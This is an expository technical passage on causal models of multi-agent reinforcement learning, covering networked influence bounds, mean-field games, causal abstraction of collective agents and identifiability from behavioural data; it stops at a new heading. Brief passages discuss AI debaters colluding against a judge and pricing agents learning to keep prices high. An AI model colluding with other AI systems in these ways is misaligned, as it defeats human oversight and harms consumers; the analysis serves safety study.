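If no chain of arrows leads from $X$ to $Y$, replacing the equation for $X$ leaves $Y$ unchanged for every draw of the noise, and so in every run as well as on average. This is because we can compute $Y$ using only the equations for $Y$ and the variables from which a chain of arrows leads to $Y$. Those equations depend only on these variables and noise, and $X$ is not one of these variables.

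Another example is a line of five road intersections, each jammed or clear at any step. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, study networks like this, in which an agent's next state depends on its own state and action and on its neighbours' states, and its policy depends only on its own state. A change in one agent's state can therefore travel at most one link per step, so a jam at intersection 1 takes at least four steps to affect intersection 5. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) uses the same induction to show that an agent's action at step $t$ can depend only on starting conditions within $t$ links.

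For example, suppose that under the controllers' current policies, the probability that an intersection is jammed at the next step is 0.1, plus 0.4 if it is jammed now, plus 0.2 for each jammed neighbour. The table shows how many percentage points a jam at intersection 1 at step 0 adds to the probability of a jam at each intersection.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
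| 1 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

The zeros follow from the graph and would be the same for any probabilities.

The speed limit depends on what agents observe. If each agent reacts to its neighbours' states, and its actions directly affect its neighbours, then intersection 1's state can change intersection 2's action, which changes intersection 3's next state. The jam then reaches intersection 5 in two steps. *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) allows policies to observe agents up to $\kappa_\pi$ links away, so influence can travel $\kappa_\pi + 1$ links per step.

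The argument also covers agents that are still learning, as long as each agent's learning algorithm uses only information from that agent and its neighbours. We count everything the algorithm stores as part of the agent's state. In the basic model, agent 5 needs at least four steps to react to something only agent 1 has seen, whatever the agents have learned. This rules out one type of emergent behaviour, fast coordination between distant agents.

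In practice, training often connects agents that are far apart in the environment:

- If all five agents learn from their average reward, agent 1's action changes that reward, which changes agent 5's policy at its next update.
- A shared critic, which estimates future rewards from everyone's experience, also carries influence from agent 1 to agent 5 in a single update.
- A shared replay buffer stores past experience for training. Agent 5 may draw on agent 1's experience immediately or thousands of steps later.
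- A shared training set adds a path only if the agents' outputs enter it. Two pricing programs trained on the same old sales data may set similar prices, but fixing one program's price does not affect the other until new sales enter the data.

The first three paths disappear when training stops, unless the frozen agents also observe the shared quantities.

### Influence that fades with distance

From step 4 onwards, the graph no longer rules out an effect of intersection 1 on intersection 5. Qu and colleagues instead limit its size. Let $Q_i(s, a)$ be the expected discounted sum of agent $i$'s own rewards if the group starts with joint state $s$ and joint action $a$ and then follows fixed policies. The $(c, \rho)$ exponential decay property holds if, for all such policies,

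$$|Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s', a')| \le c\,\rho^{\kappa+1}$$

whenever the two starting points differ only at agents more than $\kappa$ links from agent $i$.

For agents that discount future rewards, the property follows from the speed limit. A difference more than $\kappa$ links away cannot reach agent $i$ before step $\kappa + 1$. If rewards lie between 0 and $\bar r$, each later reward changes by at most $\bar r$ in expectation, so the total change is at most

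$$\sum_{t \ge \kappa+1} \gamma^t \bar r = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{\kappa+1}.$$

So $c = \bar r/(1-\gamma)$ and $\rho = \gamma$ always work. Suppose each intersection earns 1 for every step it is clear, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Then $c = 10$ and $\rho = 0.9$. Intersection 1 is more than three links from intersection 5, so its starting state can change intersection 5's value by at most $10 \cdot 0.9^4 \approx 6.56$. This bound is weak, since values can only range from 0 to 10. At $\kappa = 50$ the bound falls to about 0.05.

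No smaller bound would hold for every network. If intersection 1 never changes its state and every other intersection copies its left-hand neighbour, the difference at intersection 5 is exactly 6.56. With the probabilities in the table, it is about 0.014.

The bound can therefore decay at rate $\gamma$ even when agents affect one another strongly. In the copying network, a single jam eventually spreads to the whole line, and the bound shrinks with distance only because the jam takes time to arrive and agents discount later rewards.

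If disturbances also die out, the bound tightens. In the table's example, the three coefficients add up to 0.8, so the largest effect on any intersection shrinks to at most 0.8 times its size at every step. The difference in intersection 5's value is then at most $\sum_{t\ge4} (0.9 \cdot 0.8)^t \approx 0.96$. Qu and colleagues prove a similar result for any network in which, under all policies, the starting point's effect on each agent's state and action decays exponentially.

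Without discounting, some condition like this is necessary. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) gives a sufficient one, based on the largest effects that an agent's neighbours' states, and its own state and action, can have on the distribution of its next state. If these effects sum to at most $\rho < 1$ for every agent, exponential decay holds at rate $\rho$. The copying intersections fail this condition, but the intersections in the table meet it with $\rho = 0.8$, provided that changing the signals can lower the 0.4 but not raise it.

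A more detailed causal graph can show which nearby variables don't matter either. In *Causality Meets Locality*, Liang, Shi and colleagues (2025) start from the variables that directly affect an agent's reward and trace their causes back, one step and one link at a time. An agent that keeps only these variables from its $\kappa$-link neighbourhood has an error of at most $2\bar r\gamma^{\kappa+1}/(1-\gamma)$ in its value function, twice the original bound. Liang and colleagues take the original bound from Qu and colleagues' basic model, but the policies in Liang and colleagues' model also react to neighbours' states, so influence can reach an agent's reward one step sooner. For $\kappa \ge 1$, the original bound should therefore have exponent $\kappa$, which makes it 11 per cent larger at $\gamma = 0.9$.

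### What local learners reach

Exponential decay lets agents learn a shared task from local information. If each intersection has two states and two signal settings, a table of values for 100 intersections needs $4^{100}$ entries, or about $10^{60}$, while a table that covers only an intersection and its two neighbours needs 64.

In Qu and colleagues' algorithm, each agent estimates its own future rewards from the states and actions within $\kappa$ links. It then combines the estimates of agents within $\kappa$ links to work out how changing its policy would affect the group's average reward, and adjusts its policy slightly to raise that average. These exchanges add paths to the graph. Each estimate can depend on information from up to $\kappa$ links further away, so one update can carry influence across $2\kappa$ links.

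Qu and colleagues prove that the policies approach a stationary point of the shared objective, where no small change in the policies makes much difference to the average reward. They assume that the agents keep visiting every local combination of states and actions, whichever policies they use, and that the gradient changes smoothly. With high probability, the average squared gradient over training then falls towards a level of at most

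$$\frac{12 L^2 c\,\bar r}{(1-\gamma)^5}\,\rho^{\kappa+1},$$

where $L$ limits how sensitive the policies are to their parameters.

This number can be very large. With $L = 1$, $\bar r = 1$, $c = 10$ and $\rho = \gamma = 0.9$, it is 12 million times $0.9^{\kappa+1}$. Getting it below 0.01 requires $\kappa = 198$, far more than the length of most networks one would want to control. Even if disturbances die out as in the table, it still requires $\kappa = 62$. The errors in practice may be much smaller, as intersection 5's value suggests, but the theorem does not guarantee this. In a dense network, even $\kappa = 1$ can include nearly every agent, and the local tables become as unmanageable as the global one.

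The guarantee also leaves open which stationary point the agents reach. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, show that this gap is unavoidable without further assumptions. One of their examples is the earlier coordination game, where matching on the better option pays 2 and matching on the worse one pays 1. If the agents choose the better option with probabilities $p$ and $q$, each expects

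$$J = 2pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

The slopes are $3q - 1$ in $p$ and $3p - 1$ in $q$. If both probabilities start below one third, gradient learners end up always choosing the worse option, even though both agents observe everything and have the same objective.

Zhang and colleagues' other example shows that with limited observation, a stationary point need not even be a Nash equilibrium. This can happen, for instance, when a single agent acts twice, cannot tell the two occasions apart, and earns 2 for choosing the better option both times, 1 for choosing the worse one both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it always chooses the worse option, no small change in its policy helps, but switching completely to the better option would double its reward.

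Adding a bonus for random behaviour can remove the poor stationary points. Zhang and colleagues add the entropy of each agent's policy, a measure of its randomness, to the objective. If the bonus is strong enough and the agents explore enough, the algorithm converges to the global optimum of the new objective, up to estimation and approximation errors. In the two-agent game, any weight above 0.75 makes the objective strictly concave, so it has a single peak. With a weight of 0.8, the agents can no longer get stuck at the outcome worth 1, but each chooses the better option with probability 0.89, so they expect about 1.59 instead of the full 2.

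Other extensions keep the weaker guarantee or only part of it. Wang and colleagues cover continuous states and actions, but prove only approximate stationarity and assume the local dynamics and rewards are known. *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) proves exponential decay for values that include penalties for breaking constraints.

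These algorithms all maximise a shared objective, so their guarantees don't cover rival sellers or selfish harvesters. Exponential decay still holds for self-interested agents, because it concerns fixed policies.

But a distant agent's influence on what an agent learns may not fade in the same way. In the coordination game, learners that both start at 0.333 end with a reward of 1, while learners that both start at 0.334 end with 2. A tiny influence from a distant agent can therefore change which policy an agent learns, and small influences can add up over many updates.

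### Many interchangeable agents

In a dense network, distance offers no simplification, but large numbers might. A mean-field game has many agents with the same rules and rewards, and each is affected by the others only through the share of agents in each state. If 10,000 agents each toss a coin, the share of heads typically differs from one half by about half a percentage point, and this error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ as the number of agents $N$ grows. In the limit of infinitely many agents, the shares $\mu_h$ at step $h$ follow a predictable path,

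$$\mu_{h+1} = \Gamma(\mu_h, \pi_h),$$

where $\pi_h$ is the policy that everyone uses at that step. A mean-field equilibrium is a policy that is optimal for a single agent, given the path that results when everyone follows it.

Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, calculate how well this describes a finite group. Suppose that $\Gamma$ stretches the difference between two populations by at most a factor $L$ per step ($L$ now has nothing to do with policy parameters). If $N$ agents all use the mean-field equilibrium policy for $H$ steps, none can gain more by deviating than an amount of order

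$$\frac{H^2(1 - L^H)}{(1-L)\sqrt N},$$

or $H^3/\sqrt N$ if $L = 1$. In the proof, they also show that the actual shares stay close to the predicted path, with an error of order $1/\sqrt N$ for a fixed number of steps. This part holds for any policy that all agents share, so it is a guarantee about collective behaviour that does not require rational agents.

But if $L$ is above 1, small errors grow exponentially. With $L = 2$, each extra step requires about four times as many agents to keep the same bound.

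A game may also have several mean-field equilibria. The usual condition for uniqueness is monotonicity, which in its simplest form requires that

$$\sum_s \big(\mu(s) - \mu'(s)\big)\big(R(s, \mu) - R(s, \mu')\big) < 0$$

for any two different populations $\mu$ and $\mu'$, where $R(s, \mu)$ is the reward in state $s$. Roughly, a state must become less attractive as it gets more crowded. If drivers choose between two identical roads and dislike traffic, the only equilibrium is an even split. If they prefer to follow the crowd, everyone on the first road, everyone on the second and an even split are all equilibria.

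Monotonicity guarantees a unique equilibrium if the crowd affects agents' rewards but not how they move between states. Yardim and colleagues note that some learning procedures also provably converge in these games, at least in continuous time. If the crowd also affects movement, even a unique equilibrium can be misleading.

### When the crowd approximation fails

Yardim and colleagues construct a game with six states in which half of the agents start on the left and half on the right. Every second step, each agent moves to one side with a probability that depends on how many agents were there before, and this probability changes very steeply near an even split. With infinitely many agents, the population stays evenly split forever, but in a finite group, chance gives one side a slight majority and each round multiplies the imbalance by about five. For a million agents, an initial imbalance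 of around one in a thousand becomes large in about five rounds, and soon after, all the agents are on the same side.

The mean-field equilibrium is unique here, but it does not capture the most striking feature of the group's behaviour. Unless the number of agents grows at least as fast as $2^H$, each agent could also gain an amount proportional to $H$ by deviating from the equilibrium policy.

Games without a fixed end have a similar problem. If $\Gamma$ never increases the difference between two populations, the possible gain from deviating is of order $1/\sqrt N$, so halving it takes four times as many agents. Yardim and colleagues construct games that violate this condition, in which the gain shrinks no faster than $N^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)}$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, halving this lower limit takes about 96 times as many agents.

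The approximation also requires that no single agent has much effect on the rest. One message that every agent reads can break this condition, however large the group is. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method that gives more weight to neighbours with a larger causal effect, but it provides no error bound in $N$.

Even where the approximation is accurate, finding an equilibrium may be infeasible. Yardim and colleagues prove that the problem is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game, even when there are only two steps and the crowd affects only rewards. One of their proofs encodes an arbitrary two-player game as a crowd. Half of the population takes each player's role. Every agent picks a strategy in the first step, and in the second it earns that strategy's average payoff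 against the other half. An equilibrium of the crowd then gives a Nash equilibrium of the two-player game.

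## Can a causal model show whether a group acts as a single agent?

A mean-field game describes a crowd by the share of agents in each state. A still simpler approach is to describe a whole group as one decision-maker with one utility, as people do when they talk about what a country wants. Jørgensen and colleagues ask when such a description is correct, because several simple AI systems might together behave like a more capable agent with goals that none of them has. To answer this, they use causal abstraction, in which a coarse causal model must produce the same results as a detailed one.

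### Summarising before or after an intervention

Take the electricity market again, in which each of five generators lowers its output by half a unit for every extra unit the others produce:

$$q_i = u_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} q_j.$$

A subsidy to generator $i$ raises $u_i$. Adding the five equations gives $Q = U - 2Q$, where $Q$ is total output and $U$ is the sum of the $u_i$. So $Q = U/3$, which is a coarse model with only two variables.

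If every $u_i$ is 3, each generator produces 1 and the total is 5. If a subsidy then raises $u_1$ to 4.5, we can find the new total by two routes. If we intervene in the detailed model and then summarise, generator 1 produces 3.5 and the other four produce 0.5 each, for a total of 5.5. If we summarise first and then intervene, $U$ rises from 15 to 16.5, and the total is a third of that, which is also 5.5. The two routes agree for every set of subsidies that leaves all five generators producing. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) describes the general requirement in terms of the same two routes.

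The routes can give different results for other interventions. Suppose a regulator orders generator 1 to produce exactly 2 units. Total output becomes 5.2 if every $u_i$ was 3, but 4.8 if $u_1$ was 4 and the others were 2.75. $U$ was 15 in both cases, so they are identical in the coarse model. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) has a similar example, in which setting two detailed variables together corresponds to setting one coarse variable, but setting only one of the two has no coarse counterpart.

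*Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) calls an abstraction strong if every intervention on the coarse model has a counterpart in the detailed model. It also gives an example of a model that doesn't meet this condition but becomes useful once certain interventions are disallowed.

### When a group counts as one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues define agents by their behaviour. A mechanism variable is an agent, relative to a utility and a rationality relation, if it responds to every setting of the other mechanisms with a policy that satisfies the relation. It is a non-trivial agent if its behaviour also differs between at least two of these settings.

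The modeller assigns each coarse variable its own set of detailed variables. The sets cannot overlap, but some detailed variables may be left out. The coarse model is a mechanised abstraction if intervening on the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and applying it to the coarse model. This must hold for every intervention that the modeller can translate, where each intervention sets all the mechanisms in one or more of the sets. The abstraction is strong if every setting of the coarse mechanisms also has a detailed counterpart. A group is a collective agent if the coarse variable that represents it is an agent in such a model.

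The five generators pass this test. A single producer that maximised $UQ - \tfrac{3}{2}Q^2$ would choose $Q = U/3$ for every $U$, as the group does. But the generators are competing. Suppose each earns $6 - Q$ per unit of output, which gives the best responses above with $u_i = 3$. They earn 5 in total at the equilibrium output of 5, but would earn 9 if they restricted total output to 3. The collective agent's utility is not the utility of any generator and does not represent their joint interests, so a regulator could not use this test to detect a cartel.

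The modeller also has a lot of freedom in choosing the utility. In this example, the modeller chose the formula $UQ - \tfrac{3}{2}Q^2$ after solving for the group's behaviour. Any group whose behaviour is a function $f(U)$ of its circumstances maximises the utility $-(Q - f(U))^2$. The non-triviality condition rules out little, since it excludes only variables whose behaviour never changes. To make a claim that could turn out false, the modeller has to fix the utility in advance or restrict it to a narrow family.

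A shared reward, however, is not enough to make two agents a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with the earlier coordination game, in which the agents get a reward of 1 if they both choose one option and 2 if they both choose the other. If the agents play best responses and do not randomise, the detailed model has two equilibria. A single agent choosing for both would always take the option with the reward of 2, so the coarse model has only one solution and the abstraction fails. Grimbly and colleagues' traffic controllers also share a reward, so they need not behave like one controller either.

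The abstraction succeeds if each agent instead chooses as if it moved first and the other would adapt to its choice. Both then pick the better option. If the options tied, for example at 2 each, the agents might move towards different ones and the abstraction could still fail.

### An actor and a critic

Actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning split a learner into two parts. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The critic's utility depends on the accuracy of its predictions, and the actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. Together the two parts seem to maximise reward, although neither part does so by itself.

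In the one-step case, suppose that action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and action 1 does so with probability 0.7. Otherwise, the system ends up in state 0. A reward of 1 follows with probability 0.1 in state 0 and 0.6 in state 1. An accurate critic predicts

$$0.8 \cdot 0.1 + 0.2 \cdot 0.6 = 0.20 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.3 \cdot 0.1 + 0.7 \cdot 0.6 = 0.45$$

for the two actions, so the actor takes action 1. If an intervention swaps the reward probabilities of the two states, the predictions become 0.50 and 0.25, and the actor switches to action 0. Had the critic kept its old predictions, the actor would have stayed with action 1 and earned only 0.25 on average.

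This behaviour looks puzzling in the detailed causal graph. No chain of arrows leads from the actor's action through the state to the actor's utility, and none leads from the critic's predictions to the state. A standard graphical test for single agents therefore suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence the state. Earlier researchers had proposed modelling the pair as one agent but gave no argument for doing so.

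Jørgensen and colleagues prove in Proposition 17 that dropping the critic and keeping the action, the state and the reward gives a strong mechanised abstraction. In this abstraction, the action variable is a best-responding agent whose utility is the reward, and this agent has an incentive to influence the state. The proof covers all values of the transition and reward probabilities.

It also assumes that the critic's predictions are right for both actions, which best-response rationality alone does not imply. The critic's error depends only on its prediction for the action taken, so its prediction for the other action can be wrong without increasing its error. Suppose the critic correctly predicts 0.20 for action 0 but wrongly predicts 0.10 for action 1. The actor then takes action 0, and the pair fails to maximise reward even though both parts are playing best responses. A critic that learns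 from experience avoids this problem only if the actor tries both actions often enough.

### Ruling out a collective agent

For safety, one may want to prove that a group is not a collective agent. Proposition 16 of Jørgensen and colleagues is a first theorem of this kind. Suppose the coarse model is a strong mechanised abstraction, and one of its variables represents the group. That variable is not a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

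- The summary never merges two different settings of the variables that feed into the group's coarse variable. In the paper's terms, $\tau$ is injective on that variable's parents.
- Every detailed mechanism in the group is independent, meaning that it stays the same whatever the other mechanisms are.

The proof compares any two settings of the other coarse mechanisms. Because the abstraction is strong, each setting has a detailed counterpart. The group's policies are the same in both counterparts, so the group should respond to the same inputs in the same way. The summary does not merge different inputs, so the coarse response to each coarse input should also be the same. The coarse variable therefore never changes its behaviour, whereas a non-trivial agent would have to.

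The argument has a gap when the coarse model leaves out something that influences the group. Suppose the actor in the actor-critic example instead follows a fixed rule of reading the critic's two predictions and taking the action with the higher one. The second condition holds because the rule never changes. The coarse model again omits the critic, so the action has no parents in that model and the first condition holds automatically. The abstraction is still strong, since the modeller can limit the translation to the rules "always take action 0" and "always take action 1". But swapping the reward probabilities still changes the critic's predictions, which makes the actor switch actions. The action variable is therefore a non-trivial agent, contrary to the proposition.

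The proof works if the coarse model keeps every outside variable that feeds into the group, and if the group does not influence those variables. In a Markov game, actions at one step affect observations at the next, so the modeller should use separate coarse variables for the actions at each step to meet the second requirement.

Even with this repair, the conditions are restrictive. The first condition lets the coarse model compress the group's actions but not its observations, so a model that replaces five rivals' prices with their average would violate it. The second fits agents whose policies no longer change, but not agents that keep learning, because their policies depend on the rewards and on one another.

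The proposition also does not rule out behaviour that a group has already learned. Suppose two pricing agents learned to charge high prices and then stopped learning. Their pricing rules stay the same if their costs change, so the pair is not a non-trivial agent in a coarse model that keeps all their inputs, but they can still charge high prices. If they resume learning, the proposition no longer applies.

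Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could help show that AI debate is safe. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth, and the method can fail if they collude. But two trained debaters whose fixed policies lead them to collude would satisfy the second condition, so ruling out a non-trivial agent in the sense of Proposition 16 would not rule out collusion.

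### Countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues also test how well a one-agent description fits in a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on its pollution level $q_c$. Citizen $i$ of country $c$ has utility

$$a_{ci}\,q_c - b_{ci}\,q_c^2 - d_{ci}\,Q_W^2,$$

where $Q_W$ is the pollution of all countries together. Interventions such as taxes or campaigns lower the citizens' $a_{ci}$. The detailed model computes a Nash equilibrium among all the citizens.

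The coarse model treats each country as one agent with a utility of the same form, whose coefficients are $A_c$, $B_c$ and $D_c$. Its best response is

$$q_c = \frac{A_c}{2B_c} - \frac{D_c}{B_c}\,Q_W,$$

so only the two ratios matter. Jørgensen and colleagues usually estimate $D_c/B_c$ from interventions that affect only other countries. They assume that interventions change only $A_c/B_c$, and train a neural network to predict this ratio from the changes to all 1,000 citizens. They used 1,000 interventions for training and 500 for testing. The table compares the coarse model's mean absolute error, summed over the countries, with the error of a baseline that ignores the intervention.

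| Voting mechanism | Error reduction | Baseline | Coarse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) | 95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | 88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | −9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

Under VCG, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and each country chooses the level that maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities. This sum has the same form as the country's utility, with $A_c$ equal to the sum of the citizens' coefficients after the intervention. The coarse model is therefore provably exact, and the remaining error comes from estimating the translation with a neural network.

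Under median voting, each country chooses the median of its citizens' preferred pollution levels. As long as the same citizen remains the median voter, the country acts exactly as that citizen would. An intervention or a change in other countries' pollution can make someone else the median voter, and then a single utility of this form may no longer fit the country's choices.

The random dictator mechanism picks one citizen at random from each country and follows that person's preferences, so in any one draw each country behaves exactly like a single agent. The coarse model scores poorly because it predicts one pollution level for each intervention, while the actual level depends on the draw. Its poor score is therefore weak evidence against collective agency. A coarse model with random utilities might fit much better.

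For median voting, the 88.6 per cent is evidence of a good fit, but not a guarantee. The test interventions came from the same distribution as the training ones and lowered each $a_{ci}$ by at most 0.1. The simulation used no reinforcement learners. Jørgensen and colleagues computed the equilibria with formulas or by repeatedly applying damped best responses, so the results do not show whether learning agents would reach those equilibria.

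### Approximate models and new interventions

The voting study builds on a method for replacing slow simulations with faster surrogate models. In *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2024) simulated an epidemic on a grid, where each agent was susceptible, infected or recovered and could catch the disease from its neighbours. Their surrogates predicted only the number of agents in each state and ran about three times as fast as the simulation.

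Three types of surrogate were each trained in two versions, one on simulations without lockdowns and the other on a mixture of simulations with and without them. A lockdown stops all transmission for a few steps. On a test set that included lockdowns, the surrogates trained without them had about 3 to 14 times the squared error of the others. In one example, a surrogate trained without lockdowns predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections, whereas the simulation showed a clear fall. However, training on lockdowns made predictions less accurate for epidemics without them.

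Dyer and colleagues measure a surrogate's abstraction error as the average difference between the two routes over interventions drawn from a chosen distribution $\eta$. If the average is zero, the surrogate is exact for these interventions, except perhaps for a set with total probability zero. But the average can be small even when the error for a rare intervention is large. For example, a lockdown with probability 0.001 and an error of 10 adds only 0.01 to the average.

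They therefore also bound how often large errors occur. Let $d_\iota$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the simulation's results and the surrogate's under intervention $\iota$. This is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If the simulation has finitely many states, then

$$\Pr_{\iota \sim \eta}\big(d_\iota \ge \varepsilon\big) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\iota \sim \eta}[\mathrm{CE}_\iota]}{\varepsilon}.$$

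The cross-entropy $\mathrm{CE}_\iota$ is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the surrogate assigns to the simulation's results. One can estimate it from samples, but it includes the simulation's own randomness, so it can be large even for a perfect surrogate. For the best surrogate, the measured average was about 1,990. The bound is therefore informative only for divergences above that value, but even a divergence of 10 means that the surrogate assigns the simulation's results probabilities about 22,000 times too low, on a geometric average.

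*Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) instead defines the abstraction error as the largest error across all the interventions considered. A bound on this error covers rare interventions too, but neither measure limits the error for interventions outside the chosen set. For example, two epidemic simulations can agree whenever there is no lockdown and differ completely once a lockdown begins. Extending a guarantee to new interventions requires knowledge of the system's structure, such as the equations that make the coarse model exact under VCG.

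### Trained policies as strategies

The "meta-game" of trained policies that Jørgensen and colleagues propose for learning agents is an example of empirical game-theoretic analysis. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys this method, which builds a simple game from simulations of a complicated one. The analyst selects a few complete strategies, simulates them against each other, and enters the average payoffs in a table. In poker, the strategies could be aggressive, tight and passive styles of play (*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, 2018). *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) uses the method to study collusion between pretrained strategies in settings such as repeated pricing.

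A causal game built on such a table has only a few strategies per agent, so we can find its equilibria and test whether a group behaves like a single agent. The table also supports a small guarantee. If every estimated payoff is within $\epsilon$ of the true one, then at any equilibrium of the estimated game, no agent can raise its true payoff by more than $2\epsilon$ by switching to another strategy in the table.

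An equilibrium among the strategies in the table may not hold once other strategies are allowed. Suppose two sellers can either hold a high price or match the rival's last price, and all pairings earn each seller 10 per round. Every pairing is then an equilibrium. But if a third policy that slightly undercuts the rival would earn 15 against a seller that holds its price, two sellers that both hold their price are not in equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues describe how analysts search for missing strategies and add them, but for large neural networks the search can rarely be exhaustive.

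After an intervention changes the environment, the analyst has to estimate the payoffs again, and agents that train under the new rules may learn policies that are not in the table. A one-agent description that fits the old table could then fail for the retrained group. Jørgensen and colleagues leave this application to future work. Their paper appeared in conference proceedings in April 2026, and there seems to have been no published reply or follow-up by early October.

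## Can the causal model be recovered from the agents' behaviour?

The theorems so far start from a given model, with its arrows, couplings and utilities. If that model is wrong, the theorems may be false of the agents. The designer of a simulation can read the payoffs from its code, but has to study neural-network policies and other companies' agents through their behaviour. Different models often fit the same behaviour equally well.

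### Three models of the same data

Suppose we record the actions of two agents many times, always after they have settled. Each action is normally distributed with mean zero and variance one, and the correlation between the two is 0.5. All three linear models in the table produce exactly these data.

| Model | Noise variances | Forcing $a_1$ up by 1 changes $a_2$ by | Forcing $a_2$ up by 1 changes $a_1$ by |
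|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ drives $a_2$ with strength 0.5 | 1 and 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $a_2$ drives $a_1$ with strength 0.5 | 0.75 and 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Each drives the other with strength 0.268 | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.268 | 0.268 |

Forcing $a_1$ stops $a_2$ from feeding back into it, so the change in $a_2$ is the strength of its response to $a_1$.

The means, variances and correlation completely determine a normal distribution, so we cannot tell the models apart by collecting more records of this type. Yet in the first model we can prove that no intervention on $a_2$ affects $a_1$, while in the second some interventions do.

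Infinitely many other models fit too. Let $b$ be the strength with which $a_1$ drives $a_2$, and $c$ the strength with which $a_2$ drives $a_1$. The noise terms are $U_1 = a_1 - c\,a_2$ and $U_2 = a_2 - b\,a_1$, and they are uncorrelated exactly when

$$b + c = 0.5\,(1 + bc).$$

For every $c$ other than 2, some $b$ solves this equation. For example, $c = 0.8$ gives $b = -0.5$. The two actions are then positively correlated even though agent 2 responds by doing less when agent 1 does more.

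Knowing how the agents learn narrows the range of possible values for $b$. It must lie between −1 and 1 if the agents settled by repeatedly switching to their best responses, but it can be any number below 2 if they settled by taking small gradient steps.

Dadgostari and Nazemi (preprint, July 2026) prove a more general result. If every agent in a group may affect every other, no outside variable affects the group, and the noise is Gaussian, then passive data generally do not determine how forcing one agent's action would change another's. A group of $m$ agents has $m(m-1)$ couplings and $m$ noise variances, but the data provide only $m(m+1)/2$ variances and covariances. This leaves $m(m-1)/2$ dimensions undetermined, or one for two agents and ten for five. In one of their three-variable examples, two models have the same covariances to within rounding error, but the effect of one variable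 on another is 0.218 in the first and −1.352 in the second.

### What passive data can settle

Dadgostari and Nazemi define an equilibrium causal game, which combines the agents' payoffs with causal equations, hidden inputs and rules for how interventions change them. They study systems that are already at equilibrium. After an intervention, they solve for the new equilibrium without modelling how the agents reach it.

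They first ask which independences one can read off the graph. The usual test, d-separation, can give wrong answers when the graph has cycles, so they use a stricter test, σ-separation. Under this test, conditioning on a variable in a feedback loop does not block a path that continues inside the loop. The test is sound, meaning that if it separates two variables, they are independent in every model with that graph. This requires the graph to show every common cause. The equations for any set of variables that all influence one another must also have a unique solution when the other variables are held fixed.

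Leaving out feedback can lead to large errors. In one of their examples, each of two firms produces half a unit less for every extra unit the other produces. A model without arrows between the two outputs implies that they are independent given each firm's cost conditions, but their partial correlation is −0.8.

The graph test is incomplete, meaning that it misses some independences. Suppose two shops respond linearly to each other's prices, and each also responds to its own private cost. The test finds an open path between the two costs after we condition on both prices. But once we know both prices, each shop's equation fixes only the sum of that shop's cost effect and noise. If all costs and noise terms are independent to begin with, the costs remain independent given both prices. A failed separation test therefore does not prove that two agents influence each other.

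Some effects can be identified without interventions. Suppose a subsidy directly raises $Y$ by 1, $Y$ and $M$ reinforce each other with strengths 0.5 and 0.6, and an observed variable $Z$ influences both the subsidy and $Y$. Comparing cases with equal $Z$ recovers the subsidy's total effect on $Y$, including feedback, which is $1/(1 - 0.5 \cdot 0.6) \approx 1.43$. In Dadgostari and Nazemi's numerical example, ignoring $Z$ gives 2.14.

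Knowing more about the game also narrows the possible models. In a weighted potential game, $b$ and $c$ must have the same sign, which in the two-agent example restricts $b$ to values between 0 and 0.5 or above 2. If the couplings are also equal, $b$ can only be 0.268 or its reciprocal, 3.73. Neither best responses nor small steps converge when $b$ is 3.73, so if the agents reached equilibrium by either process, $b$ must be 0.268.

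Non-Gaussian noise contains information beyond the covariances, but it can still leave a choice between models. Take the game with couplings 2 and −2:

$$a_1 = 2a_2 + U_1, \qquad a_2 = -2a_1 + U_2.$$

If we solve the first equation for $a_2$ and the second for $a_1$, we get

$$a_2 = 0.5a_1 - 0.5U_1, \qquad a_1 = -0.5a_2 + 0.5U_2.$$

These equations, if read causally, describe a different game that produces the same data whatever the distribution of the noise. Forcing $a_1$ up by one lowers $a_2$ by 2 in the first game and raises it by 0.5 in the second. Best responses converge only in the second game, so an analyst who chooses the model with convergent best responses will be wrong if the agents are playing the first game and learning in small steps. Dadgostari and Nazemi warn that the same selection rule can fail in electricity markets with four or more firms.

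### Unknown sensors and targeted interventions

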